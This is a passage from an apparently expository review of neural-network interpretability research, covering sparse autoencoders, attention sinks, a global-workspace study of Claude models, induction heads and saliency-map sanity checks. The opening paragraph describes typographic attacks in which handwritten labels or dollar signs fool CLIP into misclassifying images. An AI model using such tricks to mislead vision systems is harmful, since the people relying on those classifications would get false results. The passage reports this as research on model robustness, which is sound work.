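The researchers also predicted that a label could fool CLIP if the network treats a written word much like the thing it names. CLIP gave a photograph of an apple an 85.6% probability of being a Granny Smith. When the researchers stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on the apple, CLIP gave "iPod" 99.7%. This is a good test of the network's behaviour but a weaker test of its neurons, since a network could be fooled by labels without having any single neuron that responds to both words and pictures. Another attack came closer to testing the neurons. One neuron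 associated with money responded to both piggy banks and dollar signs, and when the team wrote dollar signs across a photograph of a poodle, CLIP classified it as a piggy bank.

### Sparse autoencoders

Some units are harder to name. *Zoom In* also describes one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem with attention heads. If a network stores its features in superposition, as directions that outnumber its units, then examining units one at a time is the wrong way to find those features.

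A sparse autoencoder, the tool with which Wang and colleagues found the "toxic persona" feature, tries to recover the directions. It reads an activation vector h from the large model and computes

z = ReLU(Wh + b) and ĥ = Dz + c,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector z holds one value per feature, each column of D is the direction belonging to one feature, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise

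‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty of strength λ, like the one used to find the sentiment neuron, and it keeps all but a few features inactive. Researchers also have to fix the length of D's columns, usually at 1. Otherwise training could shrink the values in z and scale up the columns of D to compensate, which would reduce the penalty without making z any sparser.

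The penalty has a side effect that a single feature is enough to show. If the true strength of the feature is s, training minimises (s − z)² + λz, and the minimum is at

z = s − λ/2.

Every active feature therefore comes out too weak by λ/2, and a feature with a true strength below λ/2 disappears. Later versions avoid this, for instance by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest values.

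Barez and colleagues trace the mathematics of dictionary learning to sparse coding research from 1996, and date its success on models with billions of weights to mid-2024. In May 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which used dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the activations reconstructed from them accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the originals.

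One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text. This is fairly strong evidence that the feature belongs to the model and not just to the autoencoder's training data. When the team held the feature's activation at ten times its usual maximum, the model produced text in which it identified itself as the bridge.

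Pushing a feature that hard shows that its direction can influence the output. It is weaker evidence that the model relies on the feature at ordinary strengths, which ablating the feature would test more directly. The dictionaries are also incomplete. About 65% of the features in the largest one never became active. When Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of a 16-million-feature autoencoder, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with roughly a tenth of the computation. The features also vary with the autoencoder's random seed, and autoencoders can find readable features even in networks with random weights.

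### Attention that piles up on the first token

Attention maps, which show where each head draws information from, seem easier to read. In 2019 Kevin Clark and colleagues examined the maps of BERT, an early transformer, in *What Does BERT Look At?* In one head, the direct object of a sentence attended most strongly to its verb 86.8% of the time. But in several middle layers, more than half of all attention went to a marker that separates passages. Clark and colleagues calculated that changing the attention to this marker would hardly affect the output, and guessed that heads attend to it when their usual function does not apply.

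The same pattern reappeared in large language models, where it caused a practical problem. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues wanted a chat model to run indefinitely without storing every earlier token. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), they report that the obvious solution, keeping only the most recent tokens, works until the very first tokens drop out of memory, and then the model fails. They measured perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) on a book of about 65,000 tokens, using a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights.

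| Tokens kept in memory | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
| The first 4 and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| Four line breaks and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

The loss rises from about 1.7 to 8.5. The attention maps showed that beyond the first two layers, most heads sent much of their attention to the first token, whatever it was. The result with line breaks shows that the token's meaning hardly matters.

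Xiao and colleagues blamed the formula that turns a head's scores s into attention weights:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ).

The weights for each position must add up to 1, so a head must put any surplus attention on some token, but it can use one where the surplus does no harm. The first token works well because every later position can attend to it. The researchers called such tokens attention sinks. Keeping four of them in memory let models process 4 million tokens or more, up to 22 times as fast as recomputing the recent text at each step.

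*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), by Mingjie Sun and colleagues, reports that these tokens differ from others in having a few huge values in their vectors. In the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, the largest value in the first token's vector was about 2,600, while a typical value had a size of about 0.2. These huge values barely changed from one text to another. Setting them to zero made the model's perplexity too large to compute, but setting them to their averages left it at 5.47.

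Zero ablation alone would have suggested that the massive activations carry vital information. The second test shows that the model needs them to be present but not to vary, so they work as a constant, learned in training, that sits among the activations. When Sun and colleagues trained small models in which each attention head had an extra learned position to attend to, the massive activations did not form.

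Timothée Darcet and colleagues reported something similar in image models in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, published within days of Xiao's paper in 2023. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats them as tokens. In the attention maps of large models, the researchers saw bright specks in plain areas such as sky. In one model, about 2% of the patches had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest.

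Darcet and colleagues trained probes on these outlier patches. The probes located a patch in the image with only 22.8% accuracy, compared with 41.7% for ordinary patches, but they were much better at identifying what the whole image showed. On a set of aircraft photographs, a classifier was right 17.1% of the time when given one ordinary patch and 79.1% of the time when given one outlier patch. They concluded that the model was reusing uninformative patches as storage.

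To remove the specks, they added a few blank tokens, called registers, to the input and discarded them at the end. With four registers, the specks disappeared. A method that finds objects using the features of a model called DINOv2 improved from 35.3% to 55.4%, while classification accuracy barely changed.

It is less clear whether registers store information about the image. Sun and colleagues replaced the registers' vectors with averages taken over many images, and the model classified images about as well as before, so it apparently didn't need any information they held about the particular image. In 2025, Nick Jiang and colleagues removed the artefacts from trained models without retraining them, by finding the few neurons responsible and redirecting their output to an extra, untrained token.

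In work published in 2025, Xiangming Gu and colleagues trained language models with up to a billion weights using a form of attention in which the attention weights need not add up to 1. No sinks appeared, which supports Xiao and colleagues' explanation. In another 2025 paper, Federico Barbero and colleagues proposed that sinks are useful because they limit how much heads mix information between positions. Too much mixing could blur the vectors together in a deep model. By their measure, 46% of the heads in the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 had a sink, compared with 78% in the 405-billion-weight version.

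In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), the Qwen team at Alibaba tested another design, which passed each head's output through a gate that could shrink it almost to zero. The share of attention going to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, the largest activation fell from 1,053 to 94, and the loss improved slightly. Heads mostly stopped using the sink once they had another way to contribute almost nothing, as the explanation predicts. OpenAI's open-weight models of August 2025 added a learned term for each head to the denominator of the attention formula, so the weights on real tokens can sum to less than 1.

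The huge activations and the sinks occur on the same tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), by Shangwen Sun, Alfredo Canziani, Yann LeCun and Jiachen Zhu, argues that they are separate effects that occur together mainly because of where current transformers rescale their vectors. When the researchers changed that part of the design, the two no longer occurred together.

### The global workspace study

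*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) applies a theory from neuroscience to Anthropic's Claude models. According to global workspace theory, most of the brain's processing is automatic and happens in separate systems, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared space of limited capacity from which many systems can read. People can usually put such information into words, so Gurnee and colleagues looked inside the models for representations that the models could put into words, then checked whether these had the other properties of a workspace. They concluded that these representations do form a workspace, a result they describe as rather surprising. The paper uses the word "conscious" more than 200 times, according to Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026), but Gurnee and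 colleagues take no position on whether the models have experiences.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the vector h at layer ℓ and position t would change the final layer's vector at the same or a later position t′. They averaged this over positions and 1,000 texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

To read an activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's last step, which scores every token in the vocabulary. The top tokens are words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later, in an average context. An older tool, the logit lens, skips J_ℓ and works poorly in earlier layers. The new lens also gives each token its own direction in each layer. The J-space is the team's name for the set of activations that a small number of these directions, typically up to 25, can produce.

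Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The lens shows "spider" in the model's middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Opus 4.5 is given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers.

To test whether the model uses these words, the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction and left the rest of the activation alone. The answer changed to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, random swaps of this kind produced the answer that matched the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps of the middle step worked in earlier layers than swaps of the answer did, which suggests that the model works out the animal first and that the effect isn't simply due to the "ant" direction containing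 some "6".

They also represented each concept by averaging activations, without using the lens, and split that representation into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside the J-space accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variation in one experiment and 10 to 15% in the other.

| What the researchers swapped | Item the model was told to think of: new item among top 5 outputs | Two-step question: answer changed to match |
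|---|---|---|
| The lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The first column of results is expected, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output. The second column is more informative, because the middle step never appears in that output.

Other tasks didn't depend on the J-space. After a passage in Spanish, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space made the model misname the language and give "Bonjour" as its word for hello, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest lens directions at every position, over a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but barely affected accuracy on multiple-choice exams and sentiment classification. Accuracy on problems from a mathematics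 test fell less when the model wrote out its working.

The evidence that many processes use the same representation is less consistent. The team swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in sixteen kinds of question. The answer that was correct after the swap ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

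Critics have focused on the step from these results to a "workspace". Hoel (2026), in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, objects that the lens measures readiness to report, so a theory of consciousness built on it would equate consciousness with reportable information, and no report could contradict it. He adds that the cruder logit lens finds much of the same structure, and that the researchers themselves call the boundary between the workspace and the output layers "somewhat post-hoc". This is a serious objection to any conclusion about consciousness. It weakens the narrower finding less, because the lens's definition doesn't guarantee that a direction for saying "Spanish" will also determine the word for hello.

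Anthropic published three invited responses with the paper, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI, accept that the models have a privileged set of representations. They are less sure that these representations form one connected system, let alone a workspace with separate modules around it. A method that selects directions for their influence on future words will find them even if each one works through a different route.

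Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the brain theory, called the work a landmark but initially thought it lacked evidence for one of the theory's main signatures, which is that a stimulus enters the brain's workspace suddenly or not at all. According to their commentary, the Anthropic team added experiments in response. In one, the team blended the input vectors of two countries in varying proportions. Activations in early layers changed smoothly with the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the network they settled near one country or the other. Hoel thinks this shows only that the model commits to an interpretation, which any network that must answer would do at some point.

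It is also unclear how much of this holds for other models. The division of layers into three distinct blocks, with the workspace in the middle, is clearest in Sonnet 4.5, and Gurnee and colleagues say the transitions are more gradual in some models. Hoel points to an outside analysis of open models that found no such blocks, though he cautions that it wasn't an exact replication.

Neel Nanda, who wrote the third response, repeated parts of the study with two junior colleagues on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with about 27 billion weights. Nanda considers the core claims replicated. The experiments with several languages worked, but the blocks were less clean, and the experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes or a weaker model. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. This leaves open, for Qwen, the simpler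 explanation that the Anthropic team had ruled out for Claude, that "France" already contains some "Paris".

During the replication, the three researchers also discovered that the lens showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" at line breaks in verse, shortly before tokens for "song" or "poem". The same tokens appeared on crossword clues, puns and gibberish. The model missed more puns and rhymes when the researchers steered it away from these tokens, but ablating them had little effect. English may have no single token for this idea, in which case the same lens would have missed it in Claude.

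## Following models through training: induction heads

Researchers can use checkpoints to study when the parts of a model formed and what else changed at the time. The best-known such study is about induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. It grew out of work on models far smaller than Claude or Qwen.

### Two heads working together

In 2021, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. Transformers without MLPs are much easier to analyze because their output is close to a sum of the attention heads' contributions. In the two-layer models, the researchers found pairs of heads that complete repeated sequences.

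Suppose a model is given the text "plum seven chair plum". If the pattern repeats, the next token is "seven". The model is unlikely to have seen "plum seven" in training, so it has to get the answer from the input. The first head of the pair, a previous-token head in layer 1, attends from each position to the token just before it and copies information about that token into the current position's vector.

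| Position | Token | What the vector holds after layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | plum | "plum", with nothing before it |
| 2 | seven | "seven", preceded by "plum" |
| 3 | chair | "chair", preceded by "seven" |
| 4 | plum | "plum", preceded by "chair" |

The second head, in layer 2, is the induction head. It attends to earlier positions whose token came after a copy of the current token. At position 4 the current token is "plum", so the head attends to position 2, copies "seven" and makes it more likely as the next token. If "seven" comes next, the two heads find position 3 in the same way and predict "chair", so they can repeat a long passage one token at a time.

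One layer is not enough because of how a head decides where to attend. Its score for attending from position i to position j is

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ,

where the head calculates the query qᵢ from the vector at position i and the key kⱼ from the vector at position j. In the first layer, the vector at position 2 contains "seven" but nothing about its neighbour. A first-layer head at the second "plum" therefore can't tell whether "seven" had followed "plum" or "chair". An earlier layer has to add that information first. One-layer models do form heads that copy earlier tokens, but these heads can't pick out the token that followed the last "plum".

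A model can also reach the same result in another way. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes evidence that in GPT-2 an earlier head finds the first "plum" and passes its position to the induction head, which then attends to the next position.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found a previous-token head and an induction head in his own two-layer models. To test how well the usual description fits them, he replaced each head's attention with an idealised pattern and measured how much this repaired the damage caused by ablating the head, as he reports in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. For the previous-token head, the idealised pattern repaired 99% of the damage. For the induction head, attending to exact matches (and otherwise to the first token) repaired about 65%, and adding matches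 on the two preceding tokens repaired another 10%. About a quarter of the induction head's effect therefore came from something these patterns leave out.

### The bump in the loss curve

Olsson and colleagues, also at Anthropic, wanted to know whether induction heads matter in larger models. They couldn't trace the mechanism through the weights of models with MLPs, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated string of random tokens. During the second copy, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token in the first copy, which they called prefix matching, and make the model more likely to predict that token next.

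The researchers followed 34 transformers through training. These included twelve small models with one to six layers, six larger ones with 13 million to 13 billion weights, and variants with a different design or training text. They had 200 checkpoints for each small model but only 14 or 15 for each large one.

Researchers use "in-context learning" in two ways. Many mean few-shot learning, in which a model reads a few worked examples of a task and then does the next one. Olsson and colleagues used the broader meaning, which is that predictions improve as the model reads more text. Their in-context learning score was

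L₅₀₀ − L₅₀,

the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. The choice of 500 and 50 was somewhat arbitrary, but other positions gave similar results.

Early in training, the loss on the 500th token was less than 0.15 below the loss on the 50th. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the gap widened to about 0.4 and stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gave the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gave the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, which for the large models was 1 to 2% of the way through training.

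The loss curve also has a bump in this window, where the loss falls more steeply for a while than it does just before or after. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues think this may be why one-layer models didn't fit Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws.

According to the paper's list of contributions, Chris Olah discovered the bump in a two-layer model. He suggested checking which tokens' losses changed most across it, and connected it to in-context learning. Catherine Olsson then did most of the research. It is unclear from the list whether Olah was looking for a bump. The order of events suggests he noticed it first and worked out its meaning afterwards, but this is an inference from a few sentences.

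Neel Nanda, another of the researchers, said in his AXRP interview that people working on such projects usually explore until they have enough messy evidence to believe an explanation, then work to confirm it. In this project, major bugs in the code invalidated results several times, and the team had to rerun the experiments. He suspects that most circuits form suddenly, and that researchers noticed induction heads because their effect was so large.

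The team checked individual tokens and found that predictions changed during the bump in the way an induction head would change them. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

### Six arguments

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, including those that match similar as well as identical tokens, might account for most in-context learning in large transformers. They called their evidence preliminary and graded each argument for the claim. The table lists these grades.

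| Argument | Kind of evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Induction heads form when in-context learning improves | Correlational | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 2. A change of design shifts both together | Causal | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| 3. Ablating induction heads reduces in-context learning | Causal | Strong | Medium | No data |
| 4. Some induction heads also do more abstract tasks | Examples | – | – | Plausibility only |
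| 5. The weights explain how the heads work | Reasoning from the mechanism | Weak | – | – |
| 6. Large models behave like small ones in other measurements | Analogy | – | – | Analogy only |
| Overall | | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also makes a weaker claim, that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning. It rates the overall evidence for this claim as strong and causal in small models, with or without MLP layers, and as medium in large models.

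Olsson and colleagues point out an obvious weakness in the first argument. The bump may mark the point when a model first learns to combine heads in different layers. Induction heads could then form alongside other mechanisms, and those might cause much of the improvement in in-context learning. The large models also had so few checkpoints that two changes could easily seem simultaneous. Nearly all the models trained on a given dataset saw the same text in the same order, so they are not independent cases.

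For the second argument, the researchers changed the design to make induction easier. In each head, they replaced the key at every position with a mixture of that position's key and the one before:

kⱼ ← σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁.

Here σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. They called these smeared keys. In the example above, the key at "seven" can now include information about "plum", so an induction head no longer depends on an earlier layer. If induction heads drive in-context learning, one-layer models should now acquire it and deeper models should acquire it sooner, and both happened.

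Nanda remembered the result slightly differently in his interview, saying that models with smeared keys have no bump. The paper is probably more accurate, since the team wrote it with the curves in front of them. Nanda values this experiment because it doesn't depend on how the team labelled heads. However, a smeared key gives a head information about neighbouring tokens in general, which could help it do things other than induction.

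The third argument is the strongest for the models it covers. Olsson and colleagues carried out more than 50,000 ablations, removing one head at a time from small models at every checkpoint. They held the attention patterns of later heads fixed during each ablation, because removing a previous-token head would otherwise also have disabled the induction heads that depend on it. In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning from the start of the bump to the end of training.

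They did not repeat this on the large models because it would take too much computation. The number of heads grows roughly as N^(1/3), where N is the number of weights, and the computation needed to test each head is proportional to N. Testing every head therefore takes computation proportional to N^(4/3), so a model 1,000 times as large needs about 10,000 times as much. The results are also harder to interpret in models with MLPs, since attention and MLPs may produce in-context learning together.

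The examples in the fourth argument come from the 13-billion-weight model. One induction head also followed translations between English, French and German. Another handled lines such as "purple frog: 2" and "April fish: 0", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and the second an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type, compared with about 25% if its attention had been spread evenly. These examples show that induction heads can do more than copy, but a few chosen cases can't show how much of a model's in-context learning these heads explain.

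Nanda thinks the sixth argument is correct but "doesn't deserve a number", since it only extends the other five to large models. One of the measurements it relies on, the in-context learning score, was about the same after the bump for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion weights. Large models are much better than tiny ones at learning tasks from examples, so the score probably missed much of what most people mean by in-context learning.

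### Why the change is sudden

Olsson and colleagues could see when induction heads formed but not why they formed so quickly. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studied this in two-layer attention-only transformers. Each network was given two labeled images of handwritten characters, then a third image of one of the same characters, which it had to label. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the network could succeed only by using the earlier examples in the sequence. For a long time it only chose between the two labels in the sequence and was right half the time. Then induction heads formed, and its accuracy rose quickly to 99.99%.

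The researchers borrowed an idea from optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to control chosen neurons. From the start of training, they clamped some activations, fixing them at the values they would have if one part of the circuit already worked, while the rest of the network still had to learn. If a jump remained, the unclamped part must contain pieces that depend on one another.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose success depends on the product of three quantities, and training minimises

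½(1 − abc)².

Gradient descent increases a at a rate of (1 − abc)bc. If all three start at 0.1, that rate is about 0.01, so almost nothing changes at first. If b and c are already 1 while a is still 0.1, the rate is 0.9. Each quantity grows slowly until the others have grown, and then they all grow together.

Singh and colleagues found three such pieces in the real circuit. One copies information from the previous token, another matches the query to the right key, and the third copies the label to the output. Giving the network a perfect first layer shortened the jump from about 200,000 training steps to about 75,000. When they clamped everything except label copying, the loss fell smoothly.

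They could then explain changes in when the jump happened. Adding more kinds of character made matching harder and adding more labels made copying harder, and both delayed the jump. As in the grokking result, gradual processes produced a sudden improvement.

They also found a problem with ablating one head at a time. The network was right about 98% of the time with only the strongest of the second layer's eight heads switched on, and also about 98% of the time with only that head switched off. Each of the eight could learn the task alone, but training went faster with all of them. This partly answers the question of why models have so many induction heads, which Nanda couldn't answer in his interview.

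*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) simplifies the problem further by describing a whole network, trained on another artificial task, with 19 numbers. Only three of them grew large during training, and together they formed an induction head. When the researchers let training change only those three, the head emerged slightly earlier. This confirms that an induction head alone can cause the drop in loss on such a task, though a model trained on ordinary text has many other things to learn.

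### Which heads matter for learning from examples

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, another possible explanation of in-context learning, in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. The activations of function-vector heads represent the task. If a prompt pairs countries with their capitals, these heads produce a vector that means roughly "give the capital". Adding that vector to the model's activations can make the model do the task without any examples.

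To find function-vector heads, the researchers averaged each head's output over normal prompts for a task. They then inserted that average while the model read a prompt with shuffled answers, and measured how far this restored the right answer. The top 2% of function-vector heads and the top 2% of induction heads did not overlap in seven of the 12 models, and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. Still, heads that ranked high on one measure usually ranked fairly high on the other.

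Yin and Steinhardt then ablated 1 to 20% of the heads by replacing their outputs with their averages, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Ablating induction heads reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads did, as earlier studies had found. But some induction heads were also function-vector heads. When they left the top function-vector heads intact, ablating induction heads in models with more than a billion weights reduced accuracy only slightly more than ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while leaving the top induction heads intact still reduced accuracy substantially.

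The result was nearly the reverse on the 2022 score. In models with more than 345 million weights, ablating induction heads changed the gap between the 50th and 500th tokens more than ablating function-vector heads did, though the difference shrank as models grew. The two studies measured different abilities, so they conflict much less than they seem to. Model size matters too, because both kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy in the smallest model, with 70 million weights, and the earlier detailed studies had concentrated on small models.

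Yin and Steinhardt also followed heads through training and found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads, while no head changed in the opposite direction. They speculate that induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. If so, induction heads could be essential to developing few-shot learning even though the finished model hardly needs them for it. Checkpoints from ordinary training can't settle this because they show only the order of events.

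### Training without the reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the idea by training two models, each with a billion weights, on the same 41.7 billion tokens. For one of them, they left out the loss on any token that completed a pair already seen in the same text. If "leys" had already followed "Durs" once, the model still read the second "leys" but learned nothing from predicting it. They called the method HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once. It removed 31.7% of tokens from the loss, which helps explain why learning to copy makes a visible bump.

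The bump disappeared in the HAPAX model. In the ordinary model, the prefix-matching scores of 12 of the 128 attention heads rose suddenly and at some point passed 80%. Only one head's score passed 80% in the HAPAX model, and it rose gradually. By the end of training, the HAPAX model was 66% less accurate at repeating random tokens.

To check that the choice of tokens was the cause, the researchers trained a third model for 5,000 steps with the same number of tokens left out at random. It repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX at the same point.

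They then gave the models 34 few-shot tasks that require more than copying, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. The researchers therefore also tested prompts in which no example contained the right answer.

| Average accuracy on 34 tasks | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
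|---|---|---|
| Usual prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Right answer absent from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The second row may make HAPAX look slightly better than it is, because copying an answer from those prompts is always a mistake and the ordinary model is more inclined to copy. But both rows are hard to reconcile with the idea that few-shot learning depends on the sudden formation of induction heads. When the right answer was absent from the examples, both models began to succeed at about the same point in training. Function-vector heads still formed in the HAPAX model, and its few-shot performance still depended on them.

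The 2022 score mostly measured copying. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated it using only tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model's sudden improvement disappeared. On all tokens, the HAPAX model's score got worse during training even as the model learned to do few-shot tasks.

However, HAPAX also discourages copying, in addition to removing the reward for it. If "plum seven" has appeared, the token after a later "plum" counts in training only if it isn't "seven", so the model learns to expect a different token. This probably explains why six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the HAPAX model made the repeated token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model. These heads still have to find the earlier match. The experiment therefore shows that few-shot learning can develop with little copying and few strong induction heads, but not that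 it can develop without any matching.

The main comparison used one seed and modestly sized models that did poorly on many of the tasks. Two more pairs of runs with other seeds and a comparison at 2.8 billion weights showed similar trends.

Other researchers have used the training data to change when induction heads form. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced the induction heads of a model with 14 million weights to the training examples that had strengthened them most. Many of these examples were highly repetitive, including strings that looked like garbage. According to Şahin and colleagues, *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) shows that making certain tokens count more or less in training can speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads in a model with 3 million weights.

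### Which part of the 2022 claim stands

The account of how two heads copy a repeated sequence has held up well. The link between induction heads and the bump is better supported than in 2022, because weakening the reward for copying removed both the bump and most of the strong heads.

Even for copying, one head's contribution is hard to measure. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that ablating the top induction head significantly impaired copying in three of the small open models it tested, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer did as much harm or more. Backup heads like those Singh and colleagues found could explain some of the weak results.

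The heads involved also change during training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked models with about a billion weights and found that the induction heads present when the circuit formed overlapped with the final set by only about a third. In one model, the two strongest early heads had almost entirely lost their induction behaviour by the end of training, so anyone who examined only the final model would have missed them.

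The broad claim was that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. The evidence is now against this claim for few-shot learning. Function-vector heads matter more there in all but the smallest models tested, and they can form when copying is weak. The claim is still plausible for the gradual improvement of predictions over a long text. Much of that improvement comes from repeated text, but none of these studies measured how much of the improvement is due to induction heads in a very large model.

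Olsson and colleagues counted heads that match by meaning as induction heads, so a defender could argue that function-vector heads are a more abstract form of induction. The heads that changed from one kind to the other give this argument some support. But if the definition covers any head that uses earlier examples to guide a prediction, it is hard to see what result could count against the claim. Induction heads may still help function-vector heads develop in ordinary training, even though other routes exist. Researchers could test this narrower claim by disabling the heads that are about to change and seeing whether few-shot learning appears later.

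## Control tests and findings that failed them

Other groups found induction heads in their own models. Some patterns that researchers see in trained networks look just as meaningful but fail a much simpler test, because the same analysis gives the same result on an untrained network.

A convincing pattern can come from the input, the network's design, a narrow choice of texts, or chance. Researchers check for the effects of the input and the design by looking for the same pattern in a network with random weights. They test other collections of text to see whether the pattern is specific to one, and use stricter thresholds or fresh data to rule out chance. A pattern can pass one of these controls and fail another.

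### Saliency maps that ignore the network

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. The simplest kind uses the gradient. If S(x) is the network's score for a class, the map shows

∂S/∂xᵢ

for every pixel i, which is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Other methods alter this calculation to get cleaner pictures. Guided backpropagation, for example, discards negative values as it works backwards through the network.

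In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers one block at a time, starting at the output, until all the weights were random. At each step, they compared the new maps with the originals. In another test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. A map that explains how images relate to their labels should look different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels.

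The plain gradient and GradCAM passed both tests. The maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomised.

Methods that multiply the gradient by the image gave mixed results. In a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird was still visible in the map after several blocks of the network had been randomized. But the map's values had lost their original signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class. The bird stayed visible because multiplying an image by random numbers leaves much of the image visible. In a handwritten digit on a black background, for example, every background pixel is zero and remains zero after the multiplication.

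Some maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Adebayo and colleagues worked out why for a network with a single layer of 3 × 3 filters, where the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. In a uniform area, the same units are active around every pixel, so the map is flat and changes only near edges. People expect a bird classifier to look at the bird's outline, so they can easily mistake these edges for an explanation.

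*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the result of the random-weight test depends on the task. Researchers made images containing more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that each network had learned to name, and it produced a different map for a random network. The plain gradient also passed this version of the test, so the test gives no reason to prefer either method.

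The two sets of results are compatible. If an image has one prominent object, its edges may largely determine the map whatever the weights are, while the weights have more influence when there are two objects. A tidy map of a single bird is therefore weak evidence about the network, even if the method responds to the weights in other cases. Passing either test doesn't show that a map is correct, because nobody knows what the correct map of an ordinary photograph would be.

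### Readable features in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied a similar test to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each size, they trained autoencoders on the activations of the ordinary model and of three random versions:

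- One had random weights throughout, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights.
- One kept the trained embeddings and had random weights everywhere else.
- One was the model as it stood before its first training step.

They also wanted a case in which the features should be meaningless, so they replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with a new random vector every time the token appeared.

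An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers often use a language model to interpret them. The language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description. It then uses the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. The score is the probability that it ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

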